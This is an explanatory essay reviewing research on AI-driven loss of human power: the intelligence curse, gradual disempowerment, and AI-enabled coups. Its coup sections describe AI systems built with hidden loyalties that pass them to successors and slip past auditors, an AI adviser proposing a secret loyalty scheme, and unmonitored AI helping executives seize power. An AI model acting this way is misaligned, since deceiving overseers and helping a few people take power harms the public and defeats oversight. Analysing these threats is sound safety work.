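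One reader objected that everything after 2028 happens too slowly. The reader argued that once AI does AI research, superintelligence should follow in less than a year, and robots could soon build more robots about as fast as grass grows. Laine replied that AI would still have to wait for expensive experiments, and that by then a shortage of intelligence would hardly be slowing anything down. At least some citizens would remain necessary for more than a decade on Laine's schedule, but perhaps for only one or two years on the reader's.

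The story also contains an odd exception to the intelligence curse. After a power struggle, the Chinese Communist Party commits itself to the permanent existence of at least a billion Han Chinese, who remain free to have children. In a discussion of the story, Laine explained that leaders' self-image is mostly what protects powerless people in it. Its American leaders see themselves as lovers of freedom, and its Chinese leaders care about the survival of their civilisation. Laine took the precedent from Christopher Brown's book *Moral Capital*, in which early British opponents of slavery acted less from concern for slaves' welfare than because slavery offended their idea of themselves as a uniquely free people.

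This fits poorly with the claim in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful actors "don't care about you out of the goodness of their heart". If pride and custom can protect people whom rulers don't need, the curse is a tendency that a culture might resist for a long time. But abolition is an imperfect precedent for protecting people who aren't needed, since enslaved people did valuable work and their revolts were expensive to put down.

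### How well the oil analogy holds

Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with mixed economies. Drago and Laine's first example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has minerals worth more than $24 trillion while nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. The example is weak because those minerals are still in the ground, so they cannot have freed the government from needing taxpayers, and the World Bank traces much of the country's poverty to a long history of conflict and authoritarian rule.

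Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better test, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the oil money. Income that doesn't depend on citizens evidently lets a ruler neglect them but doesn't force him to.

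Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they fear a revolt, which is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of why elites gave people the vote. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would help citizens after AGI. The ruler would still have an underlying incentive to neglect people, and he could go back to repression once the danger had passed. AI surveillance would also detect most plots early, and autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. A ruler with good enough machines would not need the human soldiers and informers that an Omani sultan needed.

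Norway is the hopeful case. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per citizen, and it remains one of the world's most successful democracies. Drago and Laine credit its excellent government. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had honest officials before it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine conclude that good institutions can overcome the curse but warn that few countries have them.

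Even this may be too optimistic. Norway gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and its people still staff the hospitals, drive the lorries and serve in the army. Norwegians therefore still have a great deal of leverage, so their example cannot show whether their good institutions would survive without it.

Political scientists also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Ross's 2001 study found that it does, but relied heavily on comparisons between countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil-rich countries may have been autocratic for other reasons. They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. In 2014 Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that before the 1970s foreign companies had kept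 much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised their oil industries, and the link between oil and dictatorship appeared in the data only after that.

Drago and Laine don't discuss this dispute, but it affects their argument. If Andersen and Ross are right, the curse depends on whether rulers themselves control the income. AI profits go first to private companies, and governments receive only what they can tax. An early AI economy might therefore look more like oil before the 1970s, with companies escaping their dependence on the public sooner than governments do. If Haber and Menaldo are right, oil states offer little evidence for the intelligence curse, and the case for it has to rest on reasoning about incentives.

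That logic is stronger for AI than for oil in some respects. Oil runs out, or buyers move to other fuels, which is one reason Saudi Arabia has tried to diversify its economy and loosened some restrictions on women. AI keeps improving, so a state that lives on AI revenue would have less reason to start depending on its people again. But the leading American AI companies operate in a country whose citizens can already vote, sue and own shares, so those citizens have more to defend than people in most of the worst oil states ever had.

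### Avert, diffuse, democratize

Drago and Laine think people can still break the curse, and their programme has three parts. The first is to avert catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI that escapes control, both for its own sake and because a disaster would give governments a reason to put all advanced AI under central control. Whoever held that control would need nobody else. So they oppose both a global body with the power to halt AI development and a single national AI project. They would rather have governments pay for defences: screening orders for synthetic DNA, testing sewage for new diseases, writing software that can be mathematically proven secure, and researching alignment.

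The second part is to diffuse AI, which means getting it into the hands of ordinary people. For the next few years, this involves building tools that make workers more productive instead of systems that replace them, so that companies need people for longer. Later, everyone would have AI agents that know their owner's judgement and tastes and earn money for them. The state would tax the owner's income, so its revenue would again depend on its citizens. In the budget above, the row for *W* would grow again.

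But it would refill it only on paper unless the owner contributed something the agent could not do alone. Otherwise a government could take the agent, keep all its earnings and lose nothing. Companies also face the competitive pressure that produces pyramid replacement, and it is not obvious why they would keep choosing tools that need a person once they could buy systems that don't. Drago and Laine admit that helping people compete is not a permanent fix. They see it as a way to gain time for many people to acquire a stake in the AI economy. Whether broad ownership can protect citizens remains an open question.

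The third part is to democratize institutions while voters can still insist on it. Drago and Laine want tighter rules on campaign money and corruption. They also want courts and legislatures to work faster, because a president or prime minister with AI could otherwise act before anyone had time to object. Citizens could use AI to trace which companies lobbied for a law. Drago and Laine would forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards, which would make the sixth stage of pyramid replacement illegal. They suggest a public fund with shares in highly automated companies, or a constitutional duty on governments to meet people's basic needs.

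Most of these laws would take money or freedom of action from powerful people, so citizens would need leverage to get them passed. Drago and Laine themselves say that this leverage begins to shrink when companies stop hiring junior employees, well before most voters have lost a job or have any strong reason to demand such laws.

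## Gradual disempowerment

In *The Intelligence Curse*, rulers and owners neglect ordinary people but still run the country. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), published a few months earlier, describes a broader scenario, in which people in general lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI takes over the work and thinking that kept them involved. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared that summer at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought the idea to a general audience.

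### Six claims

The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve human interests fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: by deliberate acts such as voting, and simply by being needed.
3. If the systems rely less on human work and thought, both kinds of control weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
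5. The systems affect each other, so one that drifts away from human interests can pull the others with it.
6. If enough of them drift, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may eventually be unable even to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit control, which people exercise deliberately through votes, consumer choice and strikes, from implicit control, which nobody sets out to exercise. For example, a factory owner who needs workers has to keep them alive and reasonably healthy, and a government that needs clerks can only give orders that clerks understand and are willing to carry out. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate implicit control because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

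Explicit control often depends on implicit control, since strikes and boycotts only work against someone who needs the strikers or the customers. But implicit control doesn't require people to organise, so it gives some protection even to people too scattered or frightened to bargain. They would have the least to fall back on if implicit control disappeared.

Unlike the others, the fourth claim could come true even if people kept their jobs. The owners of a website that earns money by holding readers' attention already have a reason to upset them. A human editor might have scruples about this or might not be very good at it. An AI system that tests thousands of headlines an hour could be much better at it, even if nobody told it to do harm.

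### The economy

Labour earns about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The figures overlap because one measures income and the other measures how it is spent. Ordinary people therefore steer the economy through both the jobs they choose and the things they buy. If AI did most of the work, both kinds of influence would shrink, and a growing part of production might consist of chips, power stations and services that AI-run companies sell to each other.

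Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures that push companies this way. Competition, the most familiar, works much as it does in pyramid replacement. AI is also easier to expand than a workforce, because a company can run more copies of a program instead of finding and training people. Replacing people can also free a company from laws on working hours and dismissal, which don't apply to software.

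The last pressure is that people stop investing in human skills. A student who expects AI to read medical scans in ten years may decide against the long training in radiology, and a hospital may decide not to offer it. That leaves fewer good radiologists, which makes AI look better by comparison. This could begin well before AI is good enough, because enough people believe it soon will be.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots affect their users, predicts that people will at first lose out to teams of people and AI working together, rather than to AI alone. For a while, some workers would gain influence at the expense of others, and those who gained would have little reason to object.

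### Culture

Culture here means the beliefs, stories and habits that people pass on to each other. Until now it has had to keep people alive, because only people could spread it. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today. Once AI can produce and spread ideas and do the work that keeps a society going, an ideology that harms people might outlast its followers.

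In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher who disagrees with much of the rest of the paper, calls this a great point. But he doubts that culture would turn against people as long as they had most of the money, since they would still choose what to watch and read. He also expects people who fall for manipulative AI to do visibly badly in life, so others will copy those who avoid it. That seems right as long as success depends on how people live. However, if everyone lived on dividends or a state payment, someone who spent all day with a flattering chatbot would be no poorer than their neighbours.

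### The state

The state needs people to pay taxes, provide security and run its administration. If its revenue came from taxes on AI companies, it would, like a rentier state, have less reason to listen to its citizens. If machines did the policing, it would no longer need officers willing to obey its orders.

Administration is a less obvious source of control. Every state relies on officials who have some discretion in dealing with the public. They can overlook a minor breach, delay an order they think is wrong or tell a journalist about it. An AI system could apply every rule to everyone, which would be fairer in many cases but would also remove a check on bad laws. Politicians might also ask AI which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. They would still sign the laws but might understand very little of them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that human decisions might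 in time look like "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized".

Davidson thinks it might be reasonable to let AI make big decisions if it were aligned and much more competent than people. Leaving those decisions to humans, he argues, would be like leaving them to a ten-year-old. The comparison is fair on competence, but parents are supposed to give up control when the child grows up, and the AI in a ministry might be aligned with the minister rather than with the public.

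### How one loss speeds up another

Any one of these losses might be manageable if the other two systems could make up for it. Voters could tax AI to protect jobs, for instance, or a strong culture of human craftsmanship could keep people buying from each other. The fifth claim is meant to rule this out.

Suppose a government proposes a tax on AI labour. AI companies lobby against it with money they made by replacing workers. Much of the public follows the debate through news that AI has written or selected, and the tax fails. Companies automate further, so the next government that tries faces richer opponents and has fewer wage earners to rely on. Governments can also speed up this process by using AI to influence what citizens believe and make it harder for them to organise.

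The links between the systems could also work against disempowerment. Layoffs anger voters, and angry voters can bring about regulation. Kulveit and colleagues give plausible mechanisms for the harmful loops but don't estimate how strong they are, so it is hard to tell whether the economy would overwhelm politics or politics would restrain the economy. This matters because, without the fifth claim, the paper describes several serious problems that societies might deal with one at a time.

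### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment is one of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues distinguish. In it, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, but their living standards may keep rising. They might have excellent medicine, plenty of goods and no need to work. But they could not change the direction of their world, and most business would take place between AI systems, too fast for people to follow. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide for people choosing a career, points out that some versions could look like a utopia, with benevolent machines in charge of happy people.

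In absolute disempowerment, people lose the means to live well and eventually the means to survive. AI-run companies might outbid them for land and energy, as robot industries do in Moravec's account, and the state might have no reason to step in. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, because a flourishing humanity uses a substantial share of the world's resources.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed the economics of this in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1% of world GDP and argued that the share would fall as AI made the economy larger. Another commenter answered that keeping everyone as comfortable as they are now would cost close to all of today's GDP. Both figures can be right, which suggests that starvation would probably come from neglect rather than scarcity, and that there could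 be a difficult period before growth made comfort cheap. But states have often failed to provide things that would have cost them very little, so a low cost wouldn't guarantee that people's needs were met.

### No dates and no villain

The paper's scenario only requires AI to become better value than people in most roles. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion, a war, a conspiracy or deception by AI systems, and the paper gives no dates. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the same process as an accumulation of many small decisions to hand things over to AI, most of them sensible for whoever made them. No single decision would stand out as the one to oppose.

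Kulveit and colleagues also don't say whether human influence would decline first in the economy, culture or the state, but their argument implies an order within each. People stop being needed, then their instructions have less effect, and later they become worse off. 80,000 Hours describes how this might look to people in charge. The first companies and politicians to adopt AI do well, so their rivals follow. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. Signs that the whole system is failing people appear after that. People would therefore have the least power to respond when the harm was most visible.

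Paul Christiano described something similar in "What failure looks like" (2019). He argued that AI would be very good at achieving goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, and much worse at achieving what people actually want, which is less crime. Society would increasingly be run to improve the measurements, and people would gradually lose the ability to correct it. Kulveit and colleagues cite him as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, but the second half of his essay describes a sudden takeover by AI systems that seek influence. Their paper mainly adds the claim that institutions have treated people well because they needed them, which would make trouble likely even if AI did exactly what its operators asked.

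*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, says that several gradual scenarios, including this one, assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is significant because AI development depends on investors, electricity and public order. A country with mass unemployment might be unable to maintain all three for decades.

### Would aligned advisers warn people?

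Greenblatt's main objection was that people could ask aligned AI what was going to happen. If a board of directors asked an honest and capable system whether a planned reorganisation would leave the board powerless, and the system said yes, the board would presumably choose a different plan. Davidson makes the same point about presidents and the heads of AI companies, who would have access to the best advice available and strong reasons to want it.

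Some defenders of the paper replied that people would not have time to ask whether they were losing control. They argued that when AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that gives its human managers a week to think will lose to one that doesn't. Greenblatt answered that he expected AI to make most of the decisions anyway, and that people would only have to ask occasionally.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, was torn, but suggested that an AI that gives people what they want can't be expected to make them wiser. Many people want to keep a cherished belief or avoid thinking about something unpleasant. It may also not be enough for only some people to listen to their AI systems. A race to weaken oversight would continue if half the relevant officials let their AI systems negotiate an end to it and the other half thought the idea was stupid.

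There is some evidence that people don't reliably prefer honest advice. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, looking for cases in which it might distort users' picture of reality or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. The study is better evidence about what the mass market will reward than about what leaders will ask for, because a president who wants to know if he is about to lose power is in a different position from a person who wants sympathy after an argument with a partner.

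The objection succeeds against any version of the scenario in which powerful people fail to notice what is happening. It works less well against competition, because a government can know where a race leads and still be afraid to leave it. One of the paper's authors accepted that aligned AI might be enough if coordination turned out to be easy. If it was hard, he wrote, people might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". Davidson expects it to be fairly easy, since only a few states and companies would have to agree and AI could help them. But he also describes how it could fail, with each country's AI needing to inspect the other AI's code and training data before trusting its promises, and neither country allowing the inspection. Nobody in the discussion could say how hard coordination would be.

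### Could voters stop it in time?

A slow process should give people time to learn. Davidson argues that societies will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it has begun. He thinks much of the work on it can wait until then, whereas a coup might leave no second chance. One commenter wondered why no politician would win an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the government built gold statues to AI gods.

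Kulveit and colleagues argue that feedback loops would make it hard for voters to respond, since by then companies and governments would have used their power to shape politics and public opinion. Acting earlier is also hard because the losses come after the gains. A politician who wants to slow the transition in its early years has to ask for sacrifices while services are improving and share prices are rising.

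Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments keep sending emergency relief to industries that visibly collapse, which uses up the attention they might have given to the slow decline of human work. Elections still take place, but representatives approve whatever the algorithms recommend, and after about thirty years nobody understands the decisions well enough to contest them.

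*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should start taxing AI use before they lose their reasons to serve citizens. It supports this with the false claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but the point about timing doesn't depend on that claim.

The objection that voters would protect themselves is still strong. People notice when they lose their jobs, and millions could lose theirs while elections were still honest and the police still human. Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Sahoo explains in any detail why those people would fail to elect a government that protected them. Several critics asked for a concrete story in which each step was plausible, and the replies did not give a complete one. The best available answer is probably that voters would not have time to react, if the change came as quickly as Drago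 expected.

### Would owners keep command of their AI?

Even if human wages disappeared, people would still own the economy. Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition between systems that anyone can copy should push their pay down to roughly what it costs to run them, and governments could tax anything above that. In either case, people who owned nothing would depend on the owners.

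One author replied that people might give AI systems rights, and expected this safeguard to be the first to fail. He also doubted that ownership gives people much control today. He said he knew very little about what his own shares were doing, and that many chief executives don't understand most of what goes on in their companies. His critic answered that companies still make money for their shareholders, who can spend it as they like.

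In a thought experiment from the same discussion, two groups each have a powerful AI. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Group B does the same, but adds that its humans must remain in charge. The commenter who proposed it predicted that Group A would win and that its humans would no longer control the group. Greenblatt asked why both groups couldn't survive, and whether the extra condition would put Group B at a one-time disadvantage or a permanent one.

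Some invented numbers show why this matters. If the groups start equally rich, and their wealth grows each year by fractions *a* and *b*, then after *n* years B's share of the total is

1 / (1 + ((1 + *a*) / (1 + *b*))ⁿ)

If B gives up a tenth of its wealth at the start and then grows as fast as A, it keeps 47% of their combined wealth indefinitely. If keeping humans in charge instead slows B's growth every year, so that A grows by 10% and B by 8%, B's share falls to 29% after fifty years and 14% after a hundred. B is then about 2,200 times richer than when it started, so it is disempowered only in the relative sense. But if the price of land has risen in line with total wealth, B can buy little more than a quarter of the land it could have bought at the start. Permanently slower growth could therefore turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment, at least for things whose supply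 is fixed.

Nobody knows how large this cost would be, or whether better alignment methods would eventually remove it. Davidson suspects millions of AI researchers could solve the problem within a few years. He thinks that a few people taking most of the power, or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe, is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power despite aligned AI. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome, even with aligned AI, unless something worse happens first. Neither writer offers a calculation. Davidson agrees that most people could lose their power while a few owners and officials kept theirs, so whether elites would also lose control matters less for ordinary citizens than it might seem.

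### How to measure a loss of influence

The first of the six claims has attracted less attention than the others. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay from 2026, objects that Kulveit and colleagues never measured how well institutions serve people now, although their argument assumes that institutions still work well enough to correct themselves. 80,000 Hours defends the claim by pointing out that populations have grown, become richer and lived longer despite wars and pollution. But people could have benefited in these ways without being in control. If self-correction already works badly, societies have less margin for error than the paper suggests, and laws that rely on existing regulators may achieve less than expected.

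Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's influence directly by measuring its share of the economy (separately from human labour and ordinary capital), its share of what people read and watch, and the extent of its role in government. These figures would be useful as warnings, but they measure delegation, and people often delegate without losing control, as when a patient lets a surgeon operate but can still choose a different one next time.

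*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) tries to measure control on a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, to 1, where their influence is strong. Any score would depend on judgements about which kinds of influence matter. The scale also doesn't measure how influence is distributed, so a world where a few hundred people decided everything could score well. In the paper, disempowerment counts as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* similarly defines humanity's control as its ability to set and reset its goals.

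People may find it hard to tell whether they can take a task back from AI until they try. A city that uses AI to decide benefit claims could test this by returning the work to human staff for a month each year and recording how long they took and how many mistakes they made. The city would have to keep paying people who knew how to do the job, even though it bought the system to avoid that expense.

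## AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power over a country, possibly an established democracy. Such a coup would be faster than gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anyone breaking the law or wanting more power.

Accounts of AI-enabled coups start from the premise that even dictators rely on other people. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs some soldiers to occupy buildings and the rest to stand aside. Afterwards he needs officials to carry out his orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse. If AI could do all their jobs, a plotter would not have to persuade anyone, and could later replace even the allies who had helped.

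The report concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. It would also be very plentiful. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to have chips capable of about 10²³ calculations per second by 2030, while estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run somewhere between

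10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion

copies at once. With enough chips for a hundred million copies, an executive who secretly diverted 1% of them would have a million tireless experts working out how to take power.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup more likely. One is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. If armies kept that rule for fully autonomous robots, the robots would obey an order to surround parliament. A president could defend this arrangement by saying that he is commander-in-chief and that existing weapons cannot refuse orders either. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast AXRP, Davidson said he could not be confident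 that the US Constitution, read line by line, would forbid the arrangement.

A hidden loyalty is harder to create but needs no such argument. The AI appears to serve the public or its owner while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this, especially once AI did most of the company's research and few employees were left to notice. Each generation of AI could then pass the loyalty to the next, so a change made inside the company might reach the army's AI years later. Researchers have built simple systems that hide a behavior until a particular condition occurs. In spring 2025, Davidson thought thorough testing would probably expose a hidden loyalty in the systems of the time. Testing might fail later if the company's AI were far better than the auditors'.

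The third is exclusive access to the strongest AI. Rising costs could leave only one or two companies able to compete, or a government could merge their projects for security reasons. Inside a project, managers may keep dangerous abilities such as hacking from most of the staff but not from themselves. A fast pace of progress would also stretch any lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this point about economies whose growth keeps speeding up, and the same arithmetic applies to AI. If one company is *L* months ahead of another on the same path, and capability doubles every *D* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

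2^(*L* / *D*)

A three-month lead is worth about 19% when capability doubles once a year, and a factor of eight when it doubles every month.

Each of these makes the others easier to achieve. For instance, AI that openly obeys a chief executive could build hidden loyalties into its successors. A president whose AI adviser is better than anyone else's could ask it how to win the legislature's approval for an obedient army.

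### Three routes to power

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson described three routes: a military coup, a private group building its own armed force, and an elected leader removing the checks on his power.

In a military coup, someone turns the state's own forces against it. Automated forces might take part because their designers told them to follow orders, because they had a hidden loyalty, or because someone had hacked them. Hacking might also attract foreign enemies, since it could give them control of a rival's automated weapons as well as disabling the rival. Plotters wouldn't need most of the army. Davidson bases this on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers don't want to fight their colleagues, so each unit backs the side it expects to win. A minority that captures the radio station and meets no resistance can therefore defeat a majority that dislikes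 it. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson suggested that 10% of an automated army could be enough if the other 90% did nothing.

In an AI-enabled coup, citizens lose their military leverage first, and nearly all of them could still have jobs. Davidson expects that if only the army were automated, a coup would cause protests and bring the country to a halt. Human soldiers are often unwilling to shoot protesters, but robots built to obey would do it. The new ruler could also replace strikers with AI, or have drones follow people to make sure they worked. A ruler could seize power this way without mass unemployment, but would find it easier to keep power if they no longer needed workers.

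Building a private army used to take many people and a lot of time, which made it almost impossible to hide. If AI designed the weapons and robots built them, a factory that officially made industrial robots could produce small military drones with no workers who might report it. Davidson guesses that as few as 10,000 drones might be enough to seize the most important buildings and intimidate the most important people. In a slower version, a company openly builds an enormous industrial base, and everyone welcomes it because it makes the country richer. The company then converts the base to weapons production within months, though just letting the government know that it could do so might be enough.

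When a company stages an AI-enabled coup, its staff, who could have refused to help or gone to the police, lose their leverage first. Soldiers lose theirs next, while still serving, because nobody asks them to take part. Most citizens could still have jobs if the coup is secret. An open coup requires much more automation, so many factory workers would probably have lost their bargaining power before it began.

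An elected leader would attack citizens' political leverage first. Davidson and colleagues imagine a president with sole use of a huge AI workforce. It helps his party win by a landslide, monitors the public and finds legal grounds for prosecuting his opponents. It then carries out a cyberattack, which he blames on a foreign power to claim emergency powers. Much of this follows the usual pattern of democratic decline, but AI removes two obstacles. The first is a shortage of staff, which is why governments rarely use many of their legal powers, and cheap AI could use them all. The second is officials' discretion, which a leader could remove by replacing the officials with AI loyal to him.

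This route doesn't depend on job losses either. Hugo Chávez and his successor dismantled Venezuela's democracy without automating the workforce. Unemployment would still help such a leader by making voters angry with the existing system, and revenue from AI companies would make him less dependent on taxpayers, as in the intelligence curse. But Davidson finds it hard to see how a leader could gain absolute power quickly this way. He thinks a leader might instead use his growing authority to rush through a badly designed automated army and then stage a military coup with it.

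### Project Prometheus

Davidson and colleagues combine all three risk factors in a short story. In 2030 the US government merges the country's leading AI work into Project Prometheus and gives its head, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once AI can improve itself, he gradually replaces his researchers with systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he agrees. Outside testers don't detect the hidden loyalty, and the armed forces adopt drones, tanks and communication networks built by the project. When the President tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

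The report's recommendations show where others could have intervened:

1. When the government founded the project, it could have kept several competing developers, or at least divided Reeves's authority.
2. When he replaced his researchers, the project could have insisted that separate human teams supervise each stage of the work.
3. When he consulted the adviser, it could have refused to help or alerted someone outside, and other people could have been reading the record of the conversation.
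4. When testers examined the new systems, a rival's AI of similar ability might have found what they missed.
5. When the Pentagon bought the weapons, it could have used several suppliers, so that Reeves controlled only some of them.
6. When the robots reached the White House, an independent off-switch might still have stopped them.

Only officials, engineers and army buyers have these chances. Ordinary citizens play no part in the story, which leaves out whether they still have jobs because the plot works either way.

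### A chief executive's quiet takeover

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a story Alex Kastner published in October 2025, reaches a similar result without robots in the streets. It assumes that developers can give AI the goals they want but that outsiders can't reliably check those goals. It also assumes that a fictional company, OpenBrain, is well ahead of its competitors and has a chief executive who wants power. OpenBrain's systems are called Agent-3, Agent-4 and so on.

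| When | What happens | Who could still have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | The chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He discusses hidden loyalties with a copy of Agent-3 that refuses nothing and keeps no records. | The company's board or a regulator, by banning unmonitored AI even for the boss |
| August 2027 | A few submissive employees give him the extra access he needs, supposedly for an investigation into spies. Agent-3 makes the company's AI loyal to him. | Those employees, or a rule that several independent people must approve such access |
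| Late 2027 | The President creates an Oversight Committee, and the chief executive loses his special access. Agent-4 already works for him and passes the loyalty on to Agent-5. | The committee, but only by distrusting its best AI and going back to an older version |
| Early 2028 | The government gives OpenBrain its rivals' computing power. The rivals' AI audits Agent-5 and finds nothing. | The President, by keeping the rivals independent |
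| Late 2028 | Agent-5 spreads through the economy and government, puts hidden flaws into new weapons and promotes the chief executive on social media. A friend of his wins the presidency. | The Pentagon, by using other suppliers, and perhaps voters |
| After 2028 | He fills the White House with loyal advisers, and the President becomes a figurehead. | Probably nobody |

The decisive step comes in August 2027, more than a year before AI spreads widely through the economy, so most people presumably still have jobs when they lose any real chance of controlling what happens next. A general strike that autumn could do enormous damage, but nobody outside the company knows there is a reason to hold one. By the end of the scenario, the public is prosperous and Congress still meets.

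Kastner calls the story one of a few that seem about equally likely to him. His colleagues' guesses at the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, provided AI itself doesn't take over, range from 2% to 20%. A reader of Kastner's story doubted that slanting social media could do so much. The reader guessed that, with an AI less skilled at politics than Agent-5, such manipulation could raise the odds of success by a factor of ten at most. Odds of one in a thousand would then rise to only about one in a hundred. The doubt is reasonable for the part of the story from late 2028 onwards, but the chief executive would have other options if a hidden loyalty had already spread to the army's weapons.

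Kastner thinks a government that took the danger of an AI-enabled coup seriously could prevent one fairly easily, and more easily than it could prevent misalignment. It would have to monitor everyone at the leading companies, including the people in charge, before AI became good enough to hide its goals.

### What the report recommends

Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place before AI can give plotters much help. Developers would train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help build hidden loyalties into AI systems, and they would write similar limits into their contracts with governments. No single person would command enough military AI for a coup. Military robots could report to many officers, or large operations could require approval from several people, with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

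A more tentative proposal would prohibit autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down an uprising. This would preserve citizens' military leverage by law even after governments no longer needed human soldiers in practice.

To enforce such rules, independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties, with full access to the AI and its training records. Companies would log how people used their systems and adopt security measures that applied even to their most senior executives. They would share their strongest AI with auditors and with legislators from all the main parties, but only a few supervised bodies would have access to military abilities. The law would protect whistleblowers.

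An ambitious leader could try to abolish these safeguards on the way to power. According to the report, however, some of them can't be removed without other people's consent, and many leaders might be tempted only if an easy opportunity appeared. Everyone also has a reason to support strong rules while nobody knows who would be in a position to seize power.

The reply is more convincing about company executives than about presidents. A contract limits a government only if the company is strong enough to refuse the government's demands, and Davidson said on AXRP that AI companies might be too weak to do so. Some of the rules would also be hard to apply. For example, AI has to find weaknesses in software before it can repair them, so a ban on looking for them would hurt defenders as well.

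The report advises against a single national AI project unless other dangers make it necessary, because such a project would make every institution depend on one supplier that nobody else could check. Davidson later said that a carefully designed national project might be safer than the lightly regulated companies of 2025, but that several well-regulated projects would probably be best.

### How strong are the objections?

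Davidson accepts that AI-enabled coups are somewhat less likely because large conspiracies tend to leak and most executives have never shown any wish to overthrow a government. But he expects people to move towards a coup in small steps, each of which they can justify to themselves. Volkswagen's staff built software that cheated emissions tests, even though the project was plainly illegal and needed many engineers. Someone with sufficiently capable AI might need no accomplices.

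Rival AI projects offer better protection. Two companies are unlikely to have built loyalty to the same person into their AIs, so each company's AI could inspect the other's. An army could also let one company's AI control a robot and give the other company's AI the power to shut the robot down. But rivals don't help much if they are far behind, or if politicians own good AI and ignore its warnings. In both stories the government removes the competition for national security reasons that many voters would probably support.

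Armies may also be slow to hand control of their weapons to AI. Congress has a large say in what the US military buys, and its members don't want to be overthrown. Davidson adds that a real automated army would consist of hundreds of different systems interacting in complicated ways, and that even a very capable AI might struggle to keep secret control of them all. This is a serious obstacle for a company attempting a coup. But a war could make generals less careful, and a cautious army might be easier for a company with its own weapons to defeat, since the army would be defending itself with older equipment. Slow adoption is therefore only safe if governments also monitor what private factories can make.

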